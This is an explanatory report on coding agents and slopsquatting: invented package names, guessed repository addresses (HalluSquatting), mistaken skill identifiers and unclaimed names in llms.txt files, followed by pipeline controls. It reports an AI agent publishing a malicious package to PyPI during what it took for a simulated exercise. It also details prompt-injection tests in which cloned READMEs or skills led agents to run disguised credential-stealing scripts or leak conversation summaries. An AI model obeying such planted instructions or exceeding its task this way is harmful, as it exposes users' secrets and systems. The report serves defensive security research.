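The best-known tests of agents are Park's from May 2025. Park first gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 plain models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most answers contained no invented packages, but on certain tasks the models invented two to four. Park then took the ten tasks with the worst results and ran them by hand in Claude Code, in OpenAI's Codex and in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor also had three connectors, for looking up documentation, searching the web and breaking a problem into steps.

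Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many names as the plain models, usually one or two on the hardest tasks. Cursor invented the fewest, but it still invented some. Its web search sometimes introduced errors because it returned pages about JavaScript as well as Python.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Park used only ten tasks, chosen because the plain models had done badly on them. If Park had rerun those models, some of the invented names would probably have disappeared, as 39% did in the 2024 repetition test.

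A bigger problem is that some of the tasks named packages that do not exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural hallucination, in which a model makes up a package unprompted, from induced hallucination, in which the request already names a nonexistent package. Park prints five of the tasks in full. In three of them, the task had told the agent to use every package that turned out to be missing, and these packages account for eight of the 11 missing names. An AI system had written the tasks and had been told to demand the newest libraries, so that system probably made up the names. The same thing could happen in a company where one model writes the plan and another carries it out, but these cases are weak evidence of how often a coding agent invents a package by itself.

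*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is about an attack that makes agents invent more package names, but it also reports more recent figures for agents under ordinary conditions. With a normal agent skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task), 2.0% of Claude Code's answers contained an invented package, compared with 1.2% for OpenHands and 1.1% for OpenCode, two open-source agents. All three apparently ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model that had a rate of 3.5% without an agent. That is a reduction of about two fifths to two thirds, close to Park's estimate, though the tasks may not have been the same. GPT-5, without an agent, invented a package in 1.3% of its answers to a similar set of prompts.

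Hsu and colleagues also found that the agents went on to run an install command for a nonexistent package in 1.1% to 3.3% of cases under ordinary conditions.

Some much larger figures for AI tools count invented versions rather than invented names. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reports that 34% of the package versions that coding agents chose did not exist. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* gives 27.76% for GPT-5's upgrade recommendations. Both reports come from companies that sell tools for managing packages. Invented versions break builds and waste time, but an outsider can't use them for slopsquatting, because only a package's owner can publish new versions of it.

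There is only indirect evidence for the newest agents. *YUL* (2026), a November study of outdated packages, tested two coding agents, one of them running on Claude Opus 5.5. For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly added packages with commands that request the latest release from the registry, so an unregistered name would immediately cause an error. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) also reports that agents are much better at noticing a bad package name than an untrustworthy source.

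The agents in the November study still relied on memory when no command looked up the information for them. When they wrote GitHub workflow files, which refer to ready-made components by version, both agents specified an outdated version in all 30 of their runs. For one common component, they specified version 4 although version 7 was available.

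## What happens to invented package names

Researchers can measure how often models invent package names, but it is harder to document who registers those names and who installs the packages. A registry records when a package appeared but not why its publisher chose the name, and a download count doesn't show who installed the package or on whose advice.

Researchers have registered harmless packages under invented names, and malware has since appeared under at least one name that models invented. Security companies also describe some large malicious campaigns as slopsquatting, but the campaigns' link to models is much less certain than the presence of malware.

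### Lanyado's empty package

Bar Lanyado began testing the idea in 2023 at the security company Vulcan Cyber. He put 457 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for almost 30% of them the model recommended at least one nonexistent package that an attacker could have used. He then moved to Lasso Security and ran a larger test with 47,803 questions, five programming languages and four models. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, which he published in March 2024, describes what happened when he registered one of the invented names, `huggingface-cli`.

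The models understandably mistook a program's name for a package name. Hugging Face offers a command-line program called `huggingface-cli`, but developers install it as part of the `huggingface_hub` package. PyPI had no package called `huggingface-cli`.

In December 2023, Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name `huggingface-cli` and a dummy package with a meaningless name. Security scanners download new packages automatically, so the dummy package's downloads gave him a rough estimate of this traffic. After three months, he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of `huggingface-cli`. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure of more than 15,000 for about the same period.

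Even 15,000 downloads would be a lot for an empty package, but as with the Cline release, the number of downloads is not the number of people who downloaded it. The dummy package helps estimate what share of the downloads came from scanners, but not how many were repeat downloads of `huggingface-cli` by the same project.

Automated downloads can also cause harm. StepSecurity describes a malicious package that an AI agent uploaded to PyPI during what it treated as a simulated exercise. Fifteen systems installed the package within an hour. One was a malware scanner with real credentials, which the package's code could access as soon as the scanner ran it.

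It is also unclear how many of Lanyado's downloads came from AI advice. Someone who reads about the `huggingface-cli` program in a tutorial could easily guess that the package has the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* also says the cause of the downloads is unclear.

The same doubt applies to the best-known result of the test. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February 2024 the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, contained the wrong command. The Register attributes this to AI, which is plausible, but a person could have made the same mistake. By then the command also ran without an error, because Lanyado had created the missing package. Anyone who followed the instructions would have installed his package without asking a model for advice.

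Lanyado showed in a harmless test that an outsider can register a package name that models invent and get thousands of downloads. ITPro misleadingly covered the test under the headline *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. The market research company IDC was more accurate, writing after the test that no real-world attack was known.

### react-codeshift, a name that spread by copying

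In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, began searching for npx commands that name packages nobody has published. The npx program comes with npm and can fetch and run a package in one step. When he extended the search to GitHub in December, the name `react-codeshift` kept appearing.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name `react-codeshift` to one set of changes made to a public repository on 17 October 2025. The changes added 47 agent skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions to run `react-codeshift` to modernise code that uses React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. No such package existed. The model had apparently combined the names of two real ones: `jscodeshift`, a general tool for rewriting code automatically, and `react-codemod`, a collection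 of such rewrites for React.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 with an empty package. By then, 237 repositories contained the command.

Almost all of the 237 repositories were direct copies of the original. About 100 kept the file in the same place, one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Eriksen found no major or popular projects among them. The repositories therefore repeat one mistake, and many may belong to people who never used the skill.

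The downloads are better evidence of use, but there were very few. npm counted about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. According to Eriksen, a previously unclaimed name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on the first day and none after that. He concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skills.

That is a reasonable explanation, since the skills were written for agents and few people would type the command from memory. But npm's figures do not identify who downloaded a package. A person could have copied the command, or another researcher could have downloaded the new package out of curiosity. Eriksen also does not say how many other names he used for comparison. Twelve downloads in five days suggest that somebody was still using the command, but they don't show how many agents ran it.

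Later accounts made the case sound more dramatic. daily.dev, summarising an article from the security magazine CSO, writes that the researcher found the package "downloaded from 237 repositories", but those repositories only contained its name. TechTarget writes that agents were trying to install the package every day before Eriksen registered it, but his figures begin that day, so they can't show what happened earlier.

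The case is still important because it shows that slopsquatting does not require a model to invent the same name repeatedly. Here, a model had to invent the name only once, and people spread it by copying the skill. Any agent that loads the skill receives the wrong name as an instruction, even if its own model would never have invented it. An attacker could also have found the name as Eriksen did, by searching GitHub, without paying to query a model.

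### A list of invented names that became public by accident

Two cases can't show how often people register invented names. Churilov was able to estimate this partly because of a mistake.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security staff and Socket the package names that all five of his models had invented, to give them time to respond before he published anything. The next day, the list ended up by accident in his public code repository and an open research archive. He noticed in July, but the list remained available until 7 November, and another user's public copy still contains it. Early versions of his paper also included some of the names.

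This created a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher designed. If attackers look for lists of invented names, they should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

| Group of invented names | Names | Registered by 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| Published: all five models invented them | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Unpublished: all the others | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
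| Total | 2,282 | 25 (1.1%) |

Churilov's main test was narrower. Names that all five models invent may be more attractive to register than the rest, even without publication, so he compared the published names, which all five had invented, with unpublished names that exactly four had invented. He used only names of similar length and frequency. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in this comparison, while two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered.

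Registrations are so rare that the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. At a rate of 1%, the expected number of registrations among the 104 published names is about one. If publication doubled the rate, the expected number would be about two, and a difference of one can easily arise by chance. Churilov calculates that the rate among published names would have had to reach about 10.5%, roughly ten times the normal rate, for his test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

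He also reports that his result excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. But from a starting rate of 1%, an increase of 2.5 points would more than triple the rate. A doubling is also possible, because if the true rate for the published names had been 2%, there would still have been about a 17% chance of finding no registrations among 87 of them.

The list was not very visible either. People had downloaded the archive only 20 times, and Churilov does not know how many saw the copy in his repository. Outsiders can't register some of the names on it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if someone posted a list of available names where many attackers would see it.

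The 25 registrations also varied a great deal:

- 22 were packages with files that Churilov did not inspect.
- One npm package carried malware, and npm had removed it.
- One was an empty package whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name.
- One, the only registration from the published list, was an empty package. Churilov had printed its name in the second version of his paper.

Some of the 22 may be malicious, but others may be ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the same name. Churilov did not measure how often people register equally plausible names that no model has invented. Without that comparison, the 1.1% can't show that anyone chose a name because models suggest it.

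The package with malware is more significant because at least one of the models had invented its name in April, before the package existed. The order of events fits slopsquatting, but the publisher may have chosen the name without asking a model. It is also unclear whether anyone installed the package on a model's recommendation.

### Names that had carried malware before

The models Churilov tested also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages. Thirteen were on npm, which had removed the malware before his tests and put a placeholder under each name. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages were gone but the OSV database still had records of them from before 2026.

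Models still suggest some package names after the registries have removed the malware published under them, and Churilov calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting. The danger is smaller on npm, because Socket reviewed his earlier list and judged that an attacker could not exploit a name that npm had reserved with a placeholder. On PyPI, the risk depends on whether the registry has prohibited the name.

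Slopsquatting is only one possible explanation for the 23 names, so they don't establish that it was common before 2026. Attackers and models both produce names that sound right for a task, so they may arrive at the same one independently. A model may also have learned a malicious package's name from documentation or from articles warning about it.

Some of the earlier packages may not have been real attacks, either. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, said on its show that bug-bounty researchers, who are paid for finding security flaws, accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV between October 2024 and January 2025. Many of their packages only demonstrate that an attack would work. The figure covers all of OSV, so the share among Churilov's 23 names could be quite different.

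### A rough estimate for 10,000 answers

Churilov's rates can be combined into a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company's developers receive 10,000 programming answers from models like the ones he tested.

1. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contain an invented package name, depending on the model. That makes 215 to 339 answers.
2. If 1.1% of those names get registered, two to four answers point to a package that somebody has created.
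3. Only one of the 2,282 invented names is known to have been registered with malware. At that rate, about 0.1 of the 10,000 answers would point to known malware, or one answer in roughly 70,000 to 110,000.

The last figure depends on a single package, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At the estimated rate, about 90 to 150 of every ten million answers would name a package with known malware.

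The estimate could be too low because it treats all invented names as equally common, while an attacker would prefer the ones that models repeat most. Registering a few of the names that all five models share could affect far more answers than the average suggests. The estimate also covers only about six months of registrations, and people will presumably register more names over time.

As in the 2024 study, names that attackers had registered before the test do not count as invented, so Churilov's data could be missing the most successful cases of slopsquatting.

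But the estimate could also be too high. Most of the registered packages may be harmless, and a registry may remove a malicious one before anybody installs it. The registrations were also spread over the six months, and half of the unpublished names that people registered were still free after 89 days, so someone who received an answer in May would often have got an error instead of a package.

A package that a model names may never be installed, because a developer may notice the wrong name or never run the code. An agent, however, may install the package unattended. The risk per answer may therefore depend more on how the model is used than on which model it is.

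### Campaigns described as slopsquatting

The best evidence of a slopsquatting attack would show that a package was malicious, that models invented its name before anyone had registered it, and that somebody installed it because of a model's suggestion. Reports of malicious campaigns usually have good evidence that the packages were malicious, but the connection with AI is often based on what the names look like.

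In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a campaign that had published many malicious packages to npm within 48 hours. The packages installed a program that steals data and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The article is less definite than its headline about whether this was slopsquatting, and The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenSourceMalware's researcher Paul McCarty as saying only that the packages appeared to use "AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". If the names were random, they were unrelated to the names that models invent.

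Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* offers a simpler explanation of the same campaign. The attacker seems to have automated the creation of accounts and packages, and many of the package names combine a few recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with other words. A program could produce hundreds of such names by joining words from a list, without using a model, and Sonatype does not mention model hallucinations. The campaign is therefore poor evidence of slopsquatting.

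Claims about PhantomRaven, an earlier npm campaign, come from the company Koi Security. Particle News reports that Koi found 126 malicious packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The packages listed no dependencies but fetched code from the attacker's website during installation. They stole npm and GitHub tokens, CI/CD pipeline secrets, and other credentials.

According to Particle News, the attackers registered plausible names that coding assistants sometimes suggest. Red Hot Cyber also gives slopsquatting "a special role" in the campaign, but says many of the packages posed as GitLab or Apache tools. Imitating a known tool can also deceive people who search for it or only half remember its name. The 86,000 downloads therefore indicate the campaign's size but not how many people followed a model's advice.

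In Aikido's *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas gives the example of `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package with a name close to that of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for a tool that checks JavaScript code. The malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and npm has since put its name under a security hold. A model could easily shorten the real name this way, but so could a developer. Durnas describes the attack as "already happening" in the title, but concedes in the article that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended with such names.

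OpenSourceMalware's show cited another npm package as an example of attackers exploiting invented names. Someone had reported the package, but it was still available after 168,000 downloads. As with PhantomRaven, the download count can't show where the name came from.

The closest thing to a reported victim is an engineer at the software company Softjourn. Churchill (2026) writes in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that a coding agent recommended a package the engineer had never used. Softjourn requires staff to check every package an AI recommends. The engineer opened the project's GitHub page, saw that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package. In Churchill's account, the agent had invented the name and an attacker had already registered it.

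Churchill's account is second-hand and cites reports in The Register and dev.ua. It gives neither the package's name nor an analysis of its code. A new repository with few users is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't prove that the package was malicious or that the model invented its name. The package already existed when the agent recommended it, so the agent could have found it through a search. Softjourn's rule was useful in either case, but the story is weak evidence for slopsquatting in particular.

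The malicious npm package in Churilov's data is stronger evidence than any of these better-known cases because his stored answers show that a model had invented the name before the package existed. Almost nothing is known about who published it. Security companies could make their claims more convincing by asking several models relevant questions as soon as they discover a campaign, and by reporting how many of the malicious names the models produce. This test would still be imperfect, because a model with web search might find the packages instead of inventing their names.

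### PromptMink and packages written to attract agents

Attackers can also target coding agents without waiting for a model to invent a package name. In a campaign called PromptMink, attackers published malicious packages on npm and PyPI and tried to get coding agents to choose them. According to daily.dev, the North Korean hacking group Famous Chollima wrote the packages' README files to appeal to language models. daily.dev treats slopsquatting as a separate threat.

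VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* describes a case that ReversingLabs discovered. On 28 February 2026, a change that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added a new dependency to an automated cryptocurrency trading program. That package depended on a second one, which contained malware designed to steal secrets. Someone who inspected only the first package could have missed the malware.

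The co-author credit shows that Claude took part in the change, but not why the project chose that package. The README may have influenced the model, or the developer may have asked for the package by name. The case is good evidence that an agent can help bring malware into a project, but weaker evidence that the attackers' method of attracting agents worked.

PromptMink also reverses the order of events in slopsquatting. The attackers chose the names and published the packages before any agent recommended them, so a model that never invented a package name could still recommend one of them. Web search makes an agent less likely to make up a package, but it may increase this risk because the agent may read a description that an attacker wrote for agents.

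## Invented repositories and skills, and unclaimed names in documentation

A developer may also ask a coding agent to copy a project from GitHub or install an agent skill, often giving only a short name. The agent then has to work out the exact address, and if it guesses wrong, an attacker may own the address it guessed. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit call this attack HalluSquatting.

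### Guessing the owner of a repository

A repository's address on GitHub combines the owner's account name with the project's name. Vibe Kanban, a popular project from 2025, is at `bloopai/vibe-kanban`. Users tend to remember only the project's name, so they ask an agent to "clone Vibe Kanban" (copy its files to their machine), and the model has to supply the owner. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the clone command 100 times, it named Anthropic's account every time.

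An outsider can't exploit that mistake, because only Anthropic can create repositories under its account. But if the model generates an account name that doesn't exist, an attacker can register it and create a repository there with the expected project name. The next agent that generates the same name copies the attacker's files.

Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the commands to clone 15 projects, 100 times for each project and model. Ten of the projects were from 2025 and trending on GitHub, and the other five were from 2013 to 2018. On average, the models got the address wrong in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones.

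This is probably because the models were answering from memory. Addresses of old projects appear in many tutorials and forum posts, but a project that began after a model's training data ends isn't in that data at all. The few recent projects that a model got right all predated its official training cutoff. Fame probably matters too. Each of the old projects had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The test included no old but obscure projects, so it can't separate the two effects completely.

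Only 27% of the answers about recent projects contained an address that an outsider could register, so the 92.4% figure overstates what an attacker could use. The rate ranged from 2.8% to 58% for individual projects. Most of the other wrong answers named an existing account, so following them leads to an error or to somebody else's unrelated code.

As with packages, an attacker needs a mistake that models repeat. For every recent project, at least one of the models' ten most common guesses was available to register. Models often derive the owner's name from the project's name, so an attacker could predict some wrong addresses without querying a model.

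### Searching before copying

According to the paper's abstract, agents invented addresses in up to 85% of repository requests. In the detailed results, the rate for recent projects ranges from 0% to 100%, depending largely on whether the agent searched the web first.

| Setting | Runs with a web search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Six models without an agent | none | 72.3% to 100%, depending on the model |
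| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Cursor CLI with four Gemini and GPT models | 59% to 99% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |

These percentages leave out runs in which the agent gave no usable address. This matters most for Gemini CLI, which gave none in 43% of its runs. Of all 500 requests to Gemini CLI, 47% produced a wrong address and 26% produced one that an outsider could register.

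In a separate experiment with Cursor CLI, Spira and colleagues varied the wording of the request. The agent's addresses were correct 93.4% of the time when it searched and wrong 99.1% of the time when it did not. The researchers did not randomly assign which runs included a search, but the gap is so large that searching is almost certainly its main cause.

Small changes in wording affected whether the agent searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when asked to clone one trending project, but it searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash did roughly the opposite. Users have no practical way to know which wording is safer with a particular model.

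Updates to Cursor CLI also changed the results. With the January 2026 version, Gemini 3 Flash got that project's address wrong in 65% to 75% of runs. With the April version, the rate was about 6% when the user simply asked the agent to clone the project, but still 90% when the user asked it to print a command, because the agent seldom searched in that case.

A search does not always find the right project. For one project whose name clashed with another's, Gemini 3 Flash searched in every run but still gave a wrong address in 55% of them.

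### From a copied repository to a hijacked agent

In ordinary slopsquatting, the harm comes from the package's code. Cloning a repository only copies files, but an agent often reads the README or instruction files next, and an attacker can put a prompt injection there that redirects the agent before any package code runs. Blocking install scripts does not prevent this, because the agent carries out the attacker's instructions with its own tools.

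A malicious package can also contain text written for agents, as in the PromptMink campaign, so the two attacks overlap. Spira and colleagues say their work differs from earlier studies because it targets the agent itself rather than the software that a model helps to write. That distinction has become less clear now that agents install packages themselves.

To test the whole attack, the researchers chose one trending project, which makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They registered the address that models most often invented for it and put a harmless copy of the project there. They measured how often six coding tools fetched this copy, then added hostile instructions to the downloaded files on their own test machine. Some instructions led the agent to run a script that was disguised as a setup check and sent out fake credentials. Others directed the agent to use its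 own tools, for example to send out a summary of the conversation.

| Tool | Model | Fetched the copy | Ran the script | Misused its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% | not reported |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | not reported | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% | not reported |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 35% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% | not reported |
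| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% | not reported |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% | not reported |

The last two columns show success for the whole chain, from the user's request to the harmful action. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the README without being asked and acted on it immediately. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed an ordinary follow-up question first, such as how to run the program.

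With only 20 runs per test, these rates are rough. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and for 13 in 20 the range is about 41% to 85%. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the tools, especially as each ran a different model. The tested versions also date from early 2026, and the change in Cursor CLI shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

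Spira and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, partly because a real attacker could improve on some of their crude instructions. But they also chose a favourable target: a new, popular project for which several models repeated the same invented address. Because the public copy was harmless, the test could not show whether GitHub would have found and removed a malicious one.

### Skills with the wrong name

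The researchers ran a similar test on skills for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. OpenClaw's users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace with more than 56,000 of them. Here the assistant gets the name of the skill itself wrong, whereas in the `react-codeshift` case real skills contained an invented package name.

Each skill on ClawHub has a title that people see and a separate identifier that the install command uses. The two can differ considerably, so even a user who copies the title exactly may lead the assistant to an identifier that nobody has registered. Assistants also sometimes drop a word from the name, as they did with the second most downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installs. In 40 attempts with four models, OpenClaw never installed that skill, and in 38 it chose the same unregistered identifier.

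ClawHub's installation guide seems to have caused this mistake. OpenClaw gives the guide to the model with every install request, and the guide repeats the dropped word so often that the models apparently treated it as filler. When the researchers asked six chat models for the install command without the guide, none made that mistake, though they invented other ways to install the skill.

In ten attempts at each of 14 skills, OpenClaw running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an unregistered identifier 127 times out of 140 (91%). It did so every time for ten of the skills, which fits the abstract's "up to 100%". But Spira and colleagues had picked the skills because their names were likely to cause confusion, so the 91% average does not apply to ClawHub as a whole.

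Searching helped less with skills than with repositories. Three of the skills had Chinese documentation, and when the researchers searched ClawHub for the correct skill's title in English, it did not appear in the first ten results.

The full attack succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time against OpenClaw and two smaller assistants that use the same skills, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. The researchers again measured the steps separately, first counting how often an assistant chose the wrong identifier, then privately installing a hostile skill and counting how often its instructions worked. Each rate comes from ten runs, so a true rate of about 70% could still produce ten successes out of ten. The 40% was for OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, which inspected the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them. The Claude models ran the same hidden code every time.

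### Who should prevent it

Most of the companies the researchers contacted said the problem fell outside their security programmes. GitHub wrote that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior" and that the risk came from the models and agents. Anthropic said that the report concerned model output in other companies' products and that its programme excludes hallucinations. Cursor does not reward reports of prompt injection, including requests to clone an untrusted repository. OpenAI also called the issue out of scope. OpenClaw considers a skill trusted once the user has installed it, although in this attack the user asked for a different skill.

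Each reply is defensible under the company's own rules, but none of the companies has agreed to fix the problem. Google did file a bug for its product team to assess, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. NanoClaw replied that its agents run inside containers, which isolate them from the rest of the computer. This limits the damage, but whatever the user has put in the container is still exposed.

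ClawHub gave the most constructive response. It agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk. It said it was considering reserving risky names, checking new skills for names close to existing ones, and making assistants verify a skill before installing it. It also argued that an attacker would have to get past its automated security reviews. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have easily evaded such scanners, and that one study found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

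The paper's main recommendation is to make agents search before they fetch anything. The tool that downloads a repository could refuse to run until the agent has looked up the address. In the paper's own results, searching corrected most of the wrong guesses. A user can also remove the need to guess by giving the agent the full address.

They also suggest that platforms could stop different owners from using the same repository name. This would be hard to apply on GitHub, where contributors routinely copy a project to their own account under the same name and work on it there. Reserving the most likely wrong addresses would disrupt less, but somebody would have to keep predicting them as new projects appear.

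### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

A company's real documentation can also lead an agent to an attacker's package. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models and lists its important pages. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files, two thirds of them produced by a plugin. A software company's file often includes installation instructions.

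In August 2026, researchers from Pandex reported that some of these instructions named packages or web addresses that anyone could claim. The most detailed account is a Japanese news report, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026). The researcher Alon Hertz started with about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 files from 6,214 domains. The files contained more than 237 unclaimed references, including package names on six registries and abandoned addresses on web-hosting services. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports 120 affected sites, or about 2% of the domains with files, but gives the total number of files as 8,265.

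Some of the references were typos. Others pointed to packages that had moved or no longer existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. TechRadar also lists "hallucinated documentation" as a possible cause, so a model may have invented a few of the names while helping to write the files. But the agent that later reads the file correctly copies the name the company published, rather than inventing one.

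A model that never invented a package name would therefore still be at risk. Searching corrected most of the wrong repository addresses, but it may not help here, because it can lead the agent to the faulty page. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) notes that the llms.txt proposal does not provide for signing files or checking their integrity. Signatures would protect against tampering, but not against these errors, which were in files the companies had published themselves.

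The researchers registered some of the unclaimed names with harmless packages that sent a report when installed. 三村 writes that the first report came within four minutes, from systems Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's, and that one from another such company followed within an hour. TechRadar mentions "a few dozen more". The researchers did not name the companies, which were still correcting the problem, and took no data from them.

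According to TechRadar, the tools that installed the packages included Claude and Codex. However, 三村 says the packages reported only that they had been installed, which alone does not show whether an agent, a developer or a security scanner installed them. The researchers' own tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents provide better evidence about agents. In some runs, the task named only a vendor, and the agent found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed the unclaimed package.

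Most llms.txt files probably pose little risk because nothing reads them. Ahrefs, which sells web traffic analysis tools, found that 28% of 137,000 domains had such a file, but 97% of those files received no visits in May 2026. The risk is greater for companies whose products developers ask agents to install. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) counted 7,588 llms.txt files on the 26,886 API provider websites that responded to its check.

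The AI agent that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a simulated exercise exploited a similar gap. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* says the agent was Claude and that it had found a document with instructions for developers to install a Python package that did not exist. One of the systems that installed Claude's package was a malware scanner, so scanners could also have sent some of the quick reports to Hertz.

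An outsider had already registered at least one package name that a company's documentation could lead agents to look for. Clerk, which provides login services, had instructions that could lead agents to search npm for a package named after one of its commands, but the command came from a package with a different name. 三村 reports that somebody else had registered the command's name on npm, with code that sent out information about the computer it was installed on. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to name the real package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

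## Limiting what an agent can do in the pipeline

A project can limit what a misled coding agent can do, even though nobody can guarantee that the agent will ignore a stranger's instructions or get every package name right. GitHub took this approach when it designed Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost case. According to *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

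Most of the controls are older than language models. Some would have stopped the likely attack on Cline at an early step, while others were already in place and made no difference.

### Identity and credentials

Agents often work with somebody else's permissions. Amazon's Kiro reportedly had a human operator's, and an agent on a laptop normally has the laptop owner's. If each agent has its own account, a company can give it narrower permissions, distinguish its actions from an employee's in the logs, and disable it without locking anyone out. On GitHub, an organisation can also decide which accounts may start a workflow. These rules, which GitHub (2026) announced in its March security roadmap, distinguish between individual users, roles and automation such as Copilot.

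A narrower account would probably have helped with Kiro, but it would not have helped with Cline's triage agent, whose workflow already had a limited credential. The intruder probably bypassed that credential by going through the shared cache. Separate identities also take work to manage because somebody has to track every credential, and Cline deleted the wrong publishing token even though it had only a few.

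Short-lived credentials reduce this problem because they expire even if nobody revokes them. The npm token that somebody used on 17 February still worked, even though Cline had tried to revoke it eight days earlier. A credential valid for a few minutes would have expired by then. But an intruder who is on the runner during those minutes can still use it.

Which jobs can obtain a credential also matters. GitHub stores secrets for a whole repository or organisation, and in March it planned to let projects tie each secret to a specific branch or workflow. A workflow that an intruder had altered would then not receive the secret. GitHub also planned to stop letting everyone who can change a repository's code manage its secrets.

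### Read-only access, one repository and no self-approval

Cline had already followed the most common advice by giving its triage credential read-only access to the code. But the agent could still run shell commands, and the runner could still write to the cache. Read-only access offers little protection unless it covers everything a job can reach.

GitHub's June 2026 cache rule left a gap for triage agents that run on a schedule. GitHub has since released a setting called cache-mode, which restricts cache access for a single workflow or job and closes the gap for projects that use it. The drawback of restricting cache access is mostly slower jobs. Under the June rule, an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving its files to the cache, and a project that wants those files cached needs a separate workflow to save them.

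Limiting an agent to one repository would have stopped GitLost, but it would also have kept the agent from using private code to answer questions. One compromise is to run two agents, one that answers the public using only public files and another that answers only staff and can also read private files.

An agent that writes a change should not also be able to approve, merge or release it. After the Kiro incident, Amazon introduced peer review for access to production systems. Projects that use Agentic Workflows decide how much an agent's request can do without a person, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations merge pull requests automatically. Requiring a second person makes more work for reviewers.

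### Separating outsiders' text from secrets

The most useful control for a triage agent is to divide its work between two jobs on different machines. In the imaginary date library's repository, this could work as follows:

1. A stranger opens an issue, which starts a reading job. Its runner has an agent but no secrets.
2. The agent reads the issue and writes a short request in a fixed format, such as the label "bug" and the number of an earlier issue that looks the same.
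3. GitHub deletes the runner and passes the request to a labelling job. This job has a credential for changing issues but no language model.
4. An ordinary script checks that the label is on the project's list and that the earlier issue exists. It then applies the label.

If the stranger's text contains an injection and the agent follows it, the issue gets the wrong label. Unlike Google's triage agent, this one has no key to leak. The labelling job still has to treat the agent's request as untrusted, because a script that pasted the agent's output into a shell command would reintroduce the flaw that separating the two jobs was meant to remove.

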